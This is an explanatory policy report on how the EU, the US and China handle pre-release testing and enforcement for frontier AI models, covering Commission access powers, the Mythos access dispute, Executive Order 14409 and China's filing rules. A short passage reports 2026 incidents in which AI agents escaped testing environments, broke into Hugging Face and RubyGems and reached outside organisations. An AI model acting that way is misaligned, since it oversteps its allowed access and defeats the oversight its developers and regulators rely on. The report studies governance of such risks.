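A company that refuses to sign the Code must still notify the Commission under Article 52, evaluate its systemic-risk models and reduce their risks. It must show in some other way that it complies, and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests comparing those measures with the Code and explaining any gaps. The guidelines set no date for this report, so a non-signatory does not face the Code's release-day deadline. But it may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows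 less about what it is doing.

During the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet fulfilled every commitment as acting in good faith, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's powers to demand access, restrict models and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026.

Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office expected developers to have already checked whether their models posed systemic risk. It also expected them either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. It asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their risk assessments, security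 and other safety duties.

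## Can the EU test a model before it is released?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. Lawyers disagree about whether it can do this before the model reaches the market, and no court has ruled. The Commission does not appear to have used the power yet.

### Questions, tests, orders and fines

As a first step, the AI Office can use Article 91 of the AI Act to require a developer to provide technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on a model and other evidence that it is following the law. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls this power the foundation of the whole system, because officials can't judge compliance without reliable information.

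The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information the office obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. The office may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate risks across the EU, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

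For a new model, a risk investigation is more useful than a compliance check because it requires neither a suspected breach nor earlier questions to the developer. A compliance check has to wait until the developer has answered questions and officials have found the answers inadequate. The Article 52 notice helps by showing the AI Office which new models belong in the systemic-risk category.

The Commission can ask for access to a model through an API, the interface other software uses to connect to it, or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons, set a deadline and state the possible fines for refusing. Article 92 does not require the developer to postpone a launch while officials test the model.

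If officials find a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

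Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas the EU's data protection law relies on national regulators for enforcement, some of which have been slow to act.

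### What officials can ask to see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules on access. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers did. Officials can ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. Their access may include everything the developer's own employees have, and is not limited to that.

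Access at this level allows much better tests than a customer account does. If the public version of a model refuses to write malicious software, someone testing that version learns how well the refusals work. A tester who has the weights, or an internal version without the refusals, can find out what the model could do if someone removed the refusals.

The developer must ensure that technical or other limits do not materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum standards for the model's response time and how much work it can handle. These standards matter for testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, because a tester may need to run the same task hundreds of times.

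Officials can require the developer to turn off any logging of their use of the model, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A developer that could read the testers' questions might train its next model to do well on them, even unintentionally. The drawback for the developer is that it has no record of what outsiders did with its most valuable property.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. That is probably helpful, because Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as very thin. Developers can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission can choose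 experts through an open call or from a standing list, or it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is probably the quickest route.

The regulation sets no standard timetable for these steps. The developer in the earlier example finishes training on 23 May 2027 and plans to release its model on 1 September. Suppose the Commission can act before release and sends questions on 24 May, with four weeks to answer. If officials then need two weeks to review the answers and consult the Board, and give the developer two more weeks to arrange access, testing starts on 19 July, a little over six weeks before the planned release. In a risk investigation, officials could skip the questions and start testing on 21 June. Waiting for the Model Report could leave no time for testing, because the developer may deliver it on the day of release.

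### Urgent orders to keep a model off the market

Article 5(3) of the regulation gives the Commission a faster and stronger power. It may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It also needs a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the developer seems, on an initial look at the evidence, to have broken the Act.

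The Commission does not have to test the model first, so it could base an order on the developer's own documents. The regulation sets no limit on how long the measures can last. Of the EU's powers over frontier models, this one comes closest to a power to delay a release, but it is neither a waiting period nor an approval requirement, because the developer can release the model if the Commission does nothing.

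The Commission cannot issue an order just because a model is dangerous. It must also identify an apparent breach. Suppose a developer gives notice on time, tests its model thoroughly and reports that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. In a case this serious, the Commission could probably argue that the developer had failed in its duty to reduce the risk. That would be harder if the developer had added safeguards and the dispute was about whether they were good enough.

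A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to block a model before proceedings have begun. The regulation rests on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let the Commission lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. Under the EU treaties, an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but can't add essential new elements to it. The developer could argue that this blocking power is more than a detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that an urgent order merely does so sooner. But the regulation does not cite Article 93 as its legal basis, so the developer's argument seems at least reasonable.

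### Do these powers cover unreleased models?

The argument that the EU cannot test a model before release rests on the same definitions that cast doubt on the duty to notify during training. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, reads these definitions together to mean that a model still in the laboratory is not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense and has no provider, so the Commission has nobody from whom it can demand access. The commentary treats this as a gap in the law, left by legislators who were thinking of finished products.

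Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, also describes the Act as product legislation. Gori told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Other lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

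The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the large pretraining run. Its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, tells developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This fits the forward-looking wording of Article 52. It would be odd if a developer had to report a model months before release but could refuse to answer any questions about it until then.

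These statements about developers' duties matter to the dispute over the Commission's powers because Article 92 lets officials evaluate a model to check that its developer is meeting its obligations. If a developer must assess and reduce risks during training, the Commission has a good argument that it can test the model then. That argument fails if the obligations begin only at release.

Article 5(3) may support the Commission, but its wording is ambiguous. Preventing a model from being "made available" could mean blocking its launch or stopping further sales of a model that is already out, because EU product law uses "making available" for any supply of a product and "placing on the market" only for the first. In any case, an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act to models that the Act itself excludes.

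The Commission may be able to evaluate models before release, but this is less certain than *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) suggests. The Commission's reading better explains the duty to notify, but its opponents' reading is closer to the definitions. Which reading prevails would considerably affect what officials could do with an early notice.

| Power | If the Act covers unreleased models | If it does not |
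|---|---|---|
| Information request | The Commission can ask about a model in training | It can ask only about models on the market |
| Access for testing | It can test once there is a model to run | It can test only after release |
| Urgent order | It can stop the launch | It can stop supply after the launch |

Even if the narrow reading is correct, the Commission's powers may still cover some unreleased models. If a developer is training a stronger version of a model it already sells, the Commission could argue that the two count as the same model, so its powers cover the new version too. That argument would be harder to make for a model from a new pretraining run. Giving a few European customers early commercial access may also count as placing a model on the market, even if the public launch is much later.

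Powers that begin at release are still useful when customers use a model through the developer's servers, because the developer can switch the model off. They are much less useful when anyone can download the model's weights, because an order to remove the download would not affect copies people already have.

Several incidents in 2026 made the question urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents these cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Earlier, in May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed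 to submit a report the Act required. Unless those models were already on the market, this implies that the Commission thinks the Act applies to models in testing.

### Could a missed notice justify an urgent order?

A missed notice would be one of the easier breaches to prove. Suppose the developer in the example should have notified the Commission by 15 March 2027 but never did. In August, three weeks before the launch, an employee reports this to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool, which Mätzler notes is new. The company's plans show that it expected to use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission has no notice on file, so officials could find an apparent infringement without testing the model.

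If the company argues that the Act does not yet apply to its model, the forward-looking wording of Article 52 also makes the notice duty easier to defend than other duties. An order made before launch may therefore be easiest to defend when the company has not reported the model, although the company could still base an argument on the Act's definitions.

To show urgency, however, the Commission would need separate evidence of a risk of serious damage, such as alarming test results or an incident during training. The missing notice does not make the model more dangerous, and a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP may be much weaker than others already on sale.

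The company could also correct the breach within hours by sending the notice. After that, an order based only on the notice being late would be hard to defend, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The Commission would be more likely to classify the model as posing systemic risk, demand information and consider a fine. But if it already had evidence of danger, it could use the missed notice as the infringement needed for an urgent order.

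### The dispute over access to Mythos

Before August 2026, the Commission had to negotiate for access. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) recounts that in April, Anthropic presented its Mythos model as too dangerous for public use and gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic was mainly concerned about the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so European officials wanted to know what it could do to networks in Europe.

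The AI Office held several discussions with Anthropic but did not get access, as its director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to a European Parliament committee on 6 May (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Sioli said the Office's own analysis had found significant capabilities. At around the same time, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed once the enforcement powers started in August.

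George Osborne, a former British chancellor who was leading OpenAI's talks, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model that could also find and exploit security flaws. He said the company wanted to help defend European institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. Some officials were less worried than the public debate suggested. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the committee that companies were already using weaker models successfully to repair their own security flaws.

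Anthropic changed its position over a weekend at the end of May. It told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for letting important organisations try Mythos before a wider release, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA did not yet have access. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quoted a source close to the talks who said the two sides were still working out terms for using the model securely.

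US export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models then interrupted the plan. On 1 July the Commission said that the offer had not yet led to effective access and that it would intensify discussions with the company, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). By then the EU had spent about three months seeking access to a model that other organisations were already using. Part of the delay was due to Anthropic and part to the US government, which EU law could not control.

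ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, after Anthropic had released it to approved partners in June. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing the model and credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. But it did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September, so its newest Anthropic model was already out of date. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the two sides had spent months negotiating how far ENISA could use Mythos 5.

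The Commission's new powers may have helped, since Anthropic knew that officials could now try to compel access. Access came less than six weeks after the powers took effect, but that doesn't prove they helped, because the US had also lifted its restrictions by then and Anthropic had promised access three months earlier. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and does not enforce the AI Act. Its tests could help Europe prepare its defences, but they are not in themselves an Article 92 evaluation by the AI Office.

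### Enforcement since August

In the week of the AI Office's 24 August information requests, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 1 September, the Commission announced that it had written to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests are a preliminary step that may or may not lead to a formal investigation, as The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

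The Commission sent questions about the security of the most advanced models only to selected developers. Virkkunen said it left some out because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, she said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

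OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. Euronews reported that officials found these insufficient and then sent formal requests, according to Constantin. One ground for testing a model under Article 92 is that the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. A poor response to the formal requests would therefore give the AI Office a much stronger basis for demanding access than gaps in the voluntary documents would.

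The Commission toughened its public language in September. Regnier said that developers should get their house in order and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. No Article 92 evaluation, interim order or fine had become public by early December.

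In an open letter to EU leaders, three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called on the Commission to go beyond asking questions by evaluating models and, where necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers report, including how much computation they use. This would strengthen the notice duty, because a developer's own estimate of its training compute determines whether it has to notify the Commission.

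The AI Office may not have enough staff to do all this. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that later received a request. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not cover exactly the same work, but the gap is large. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, and it can hire outside experts.

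The Commission answers demands for tougher enforcement by describing its technical compliance dialogues with developers as a "first tool of choice", and says it may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. In them, officials question developers about how they assess and reduce risks and press them to improve. This is a sensible way for a small team to cover many companies, and it let the AI Office start work a year before it could compel anyone. However, outsiders can't see what the talks achieve, and officials depend heavily on what the companies choose to tell them. The AI Office was already holding these dialogues in May 2026, when OpenAI failed to report the RubyGems incident.

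## How does US pre-release testing work in 2026 without a legal duty?

No federal law requires a US developer to let officials test a frontier model before release. The leading developers allow it anyway, under agreements with CAISI and a framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Both arrangements are formally voluntary. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the US now had a licensing system, even though no law had been passed to create one.

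### The CAISI agreements

Under the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, would test major new models and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). A company could therefore break its promise and withhold a model without breaking the law.

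On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's policies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not yet been released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. An intelligence agency could therefore test a model against secret information that a company's own testers don't have, such as a software flaw known only to the government.

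These agreements give officials much more than the 2023 order, which entitled them only to written reports. The public gets little from them, and the administration has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). NIST's announcements also include no minimum testing time and no procedure for what happens if CAISI finds a serious danger shortly before a launch.

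### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities alarmed officials in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump planned to sign an order in response in May but postponed it because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, then signed on 2 June.

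Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether a model qualifies. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, has only a consulting role in section 3.

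The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

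The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* says the benchmark could be a shift away from the compute thresholds the government used before. The benchmark can identify a small model that hacks unusually well, but it cannot warn officials as early as a compute estimate can. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

The definition covers only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

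Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. It also provides that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer that felt coerced could not win in court just by pointing to the disclaimer.

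### When the 30 days begin

Under the order, the government could vet a model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to trusted partners, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes to include companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release comes later, and the order sets no time for it. O'Brien's Associated Press report on the signing instead said that the government could vet models for up to a month before their public release.

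| Stage | Who has the model | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Government review | Officials | Up to 30 days |
| Early access | Officials and trusted partners | None |
| Public release | Anyone the developer allows | None |

Suppose the developer in the earlier example plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 August 2027 and to the public on 1 September. Officials could have the model from 2 July, 30 days before the partners and 61 days before the public. If the developer instead gives partners the model on 25 August, one week before the public, officials could have it from 26 July, 37 days before public release.

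These periods are maximums, so giving officials access for three days would also fit the order's wording, which allows "up to" 30. The government had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The order also leaves unclear what should happen if a developer skips the partner stage and releases a covered model directly to the public. The framework may settle this, but it is not public.

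### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both models went offline for everyone, including Americans, probably because a company that sells a model online may not know which of its users are foreign. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

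Commerce withdrew the models from use without using the review process in Executive Order 14409. The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework. The models were already out, so the government was not deciding whether to allow their release. Of the US measures discussed here, the withdrawal showed most clearly that the government could stop people from using a frontier model, but it relied on a power unrelated to advance notice.

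### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI told the government about its plans and the models' abilities. It had intended to release the models openly on 26 June, but instead gave them to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was doing this "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change bad news and promised to work with officials towards a general release as fast as possible.

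According to the risk analysis company RANE (2026), OpenAI accepted the request because it thought cooperating was the best way to reach wider release, but it did not want government control over early access to become standard practice. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider release, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly the next day.

The 13 days between the two launches fell entirely within the partner stage, for which the order sets no time limit. If officials can ask a developer to stay at that stage until they are satisfied, the 30-day maximum does little to limit the total delay, although the delay was short in this case. Google seems to have had a smoother experience that month. On 21 July it announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

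### A framework the public cannot read

A White House official said in early August that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft and that the administration was talking to many more companies. On 4 August several large technology companies went to Washington to review it. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish the text and would show it only to selected companies.

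A small developer that has not seen the secret framework cannot know how long a review takes, which documents to prepare or how officials will protect its model. Larger rivals that helped shape the text can plan for all of this. Most open-source developers were left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Their exclusion matters for safety as well as competition, because their releases are the hardest to reverse.

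More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter that Semafor reported in September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already requested the text, the names of participants and the legal basis on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records with certain exceptions. It had sued four federal bodies on 1 September to enforce the request, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

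The lawsuit produced records but not the framework itself. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then agreed to narrow its request. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records (60 pages) it had found in response.

The White House withheld all 30 records on its AI framework, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes one of them, a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited a draft executive order of 24 May, which it also withheld, as the legal authority for the framework. It claimed, among other grounds for withholding the records, that disclosing them could cause grave damage to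 national security.

The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming trusted partners whom the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The first is dated 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and five weeks before the framework was complete. The last is dated 17 September. Officials based these clearances on confidential customer lists received for national security purposes. So the government was deciding, or at least confirming, which customers could have early access while the rules for doing so were still in draft.

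No ruling on the refusal was public by early November, and the White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

### Should American or British officials test first?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also tests frontier models before release by agreement with developers. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until US officials had reviewed them. The administration wanted to ensure US systems were secure before companies shared models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies".

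The security argument has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, each additional organisation that holds it before those flaws are fixed adds a risk of theft or leaks. But UK AISI's testers can find problems that American testers miss, and they are less likely to find them before launch if they get access only after the American testers.

The companies did not object. Anthropic limited UK AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 after the request, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model to the institute.

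The administration soon reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that US developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later it was still unclear whether the framework restricted sharing with other foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raised in *The Many Open Questions*.

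The episode weakened a second, independent check on American models for a few weeks, without any change in the law. UK AISI's agreements did not let it insist on access, and the companies had more to fear from Washington than from London. The same pressure could affect European officials who rely on a developer's goodwill, although the AI Office can now demand access under the AI Act.

### Is this licensing in practice?

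The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technological progress and limited regulation, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order claimed to set up voluntary testing but established involuntary preapproval. It saw the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof. The progressive Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepted that no single step amounted to licensing but argued that the steps did so together, since the government now influenced the standards, the early users and the release date.

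The Center argues that the request carried an implied threat. OpenAI was free to refuse it in June, but Commerce had taken a competitor's best models offline two weeks earlier, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would understand the risk without being told. The Center also pointed to the Defense Department's attempts since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In the Center's view, the administration had already shown that it would punish companies that resisted.

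The Center also worried about favouritism. Officials could secretly give one political party's organisation early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival release a similar one. The Center had no evidence that either had happened, but outsiders could not easily detect such abuse while the rules and the list of partners remained secret.

The administration describes the arrangement as voluntary, both in the order and in the White House's public statements. The order also expressly disclaims licensing and contains no penalty for a developer that stays out. On this view, OpenAI chose to cooperate with a reasonable request about a model with serious cyber abilities, and Commerce dealt with Anthropic separately under its existing powers.

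Legally, the administration is right, because no public rule requires a developer to get approval before releasing a covered model. The system also lacks features that companies normally get from licensing, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal.

In practice the critics have the better argument, at least for the summer of 2026. OpenAI waited for a government signal before its broad launch, and the government cleared individual partners. There is less evidence that every major release now needs government approval, mainly one forced withdrawal, one delay of less than two weeks and a list of withheld messages. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to cooperate, including its government contracts and concern about misuse. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the approach as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. That description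 fits the known events better than "licensing" does, because a licensing system would tell companies what they had to do.

### The case for voluntary sharing

A voluntary system can start quickly. The first CAISI agreements needed only signatures, whereas Commerce never finalised its compulsory reporting rule. NIST says the newer agreements are flexible enough to respond to rapid changes in AI. By May, CAISI had completed its first 40 evaluations without any legal right to demand access. The European Commission has that right but does not appear to have used it.

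Willing developers may also give more useful help than those under orders, who may provide only what the order requires. A company that wants the results can make its engineers available, explain odd behaviour and hand over a version of the model without safeguards. In return, developers can learn from agencies that have expertise and secret information they lack. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to gain closer collaboration on security, although they may face more probing questions about how they built and tested their models.

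Opponents of compulsory vetting also worry about political power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that if the government can block a developer's revenue, officials can demand concessions. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict speech. A truly voluntary system avoids this because a developer can withdraw.

But a developer can also withdraw from testing for bad reasons. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major companies declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or if reviews were too short to identify the risks. The most reckless developers have the least reason to volunteer because they have the most to hide. Voluntary access therefore works best with companies that already take the risks seriously.

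Voluntary testing also depends on trust, which the June interventions probably damaged. OpenAI showed officials its plans and then had to change its launch. If developers expect openness to lead to delay, they have a reason to show officials a model later or describe its abilities more cautiously. A threat may keep companies in the system, but it can also make them less candid, and candour is the main advantage of voluntary testing.

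### The legal limits on a compulsory system

Trump would have needed statutory authority to make the order's voluntary review compulsory. According to the legal publication Just Security, courts would quickly block a permit system that had no support from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. The order does not cite a specific statute as authority for section 3.

Existing statutes are poorly suited to controlling model releases. The legal authority behind the 2023 reporting duty does not let the government block a release. Export control law can stop companies from supplying technology to foreigners, including those inside the US, which makes it a powerful tool against a model sold online worldwide, as Anthropic found. It would be much harder to use against a model offered only to verified Americans, and it was not designed for deciding whether a model is safe enough for domestic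 use.

Congress could create the missing legal duty, and members have introduced several bills on pre-release testing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order has already established part of what a compulsory system would need, a government benchmark for when a model becomes dangerous. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override.

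A new statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from publishing something until an official allows it. The amendment clearly protects research papers, so a law requiring scientists to get approval before publishing their methods would be hard to defend. Whether the amendment also protects developing or releasing a model is an open question.

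The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a federal appeals panel decided in 1999 that the government's licensing rules for exporting encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. A developer of open-weight models could argue that posting weights online is also publication. The government could answer that programmers read source code to understand ideas, but nobody reads billions of numerical weights that way. The government's case would be even stronger for a model that customers can use only through a company's servers, because the company is selling a service rather than publishing the model.

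The law's purpose would also matter. The government would have great difficulty justifying a requirement to change a model's answers about politics, because that requirement would be aimed at speech. A requirement to test whether a model can break into a power station is aimed at what the model does.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a showing. If judges treated the release of a model as speech, a licensing law would probably need similar protections, including clear criteria and a short deadline. Congress could not provide these just by making the current framework compulsory, because its threshold is classified and its text is secret.

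## Which other laws and bills require notice before release?

China has the strictest pre-release rule of any major AI power. A company there must test a generative AI service, file it with the internet regulator, and wait for officials to accept the filing before opening the service to the public. California requires developers to publish a report on a frontier model by the day they release it, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but neither state can demand to test the model. South Korea requires safety reports but doesn't tie them to a launch. In the US Congress, one bill would give officials the model 21 days before release, and another would ban companies from releasing models unless they take part in a federal testing programme.

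### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. The requirement does not depend on training compute, so it applies to services built on small models as well as frontier models.

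In China, companies have to file twice, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide. They file the algorithm with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the generative AI service with its provincial office. Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model only have to register the app with a local office.

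The developer tests the service first. The current national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on a technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, which set these minimum tests:

- The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
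- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those it is asked.
- Reviewers check at least 4,000 random items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

The limit on refusals stops a company from passing by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass the main test.

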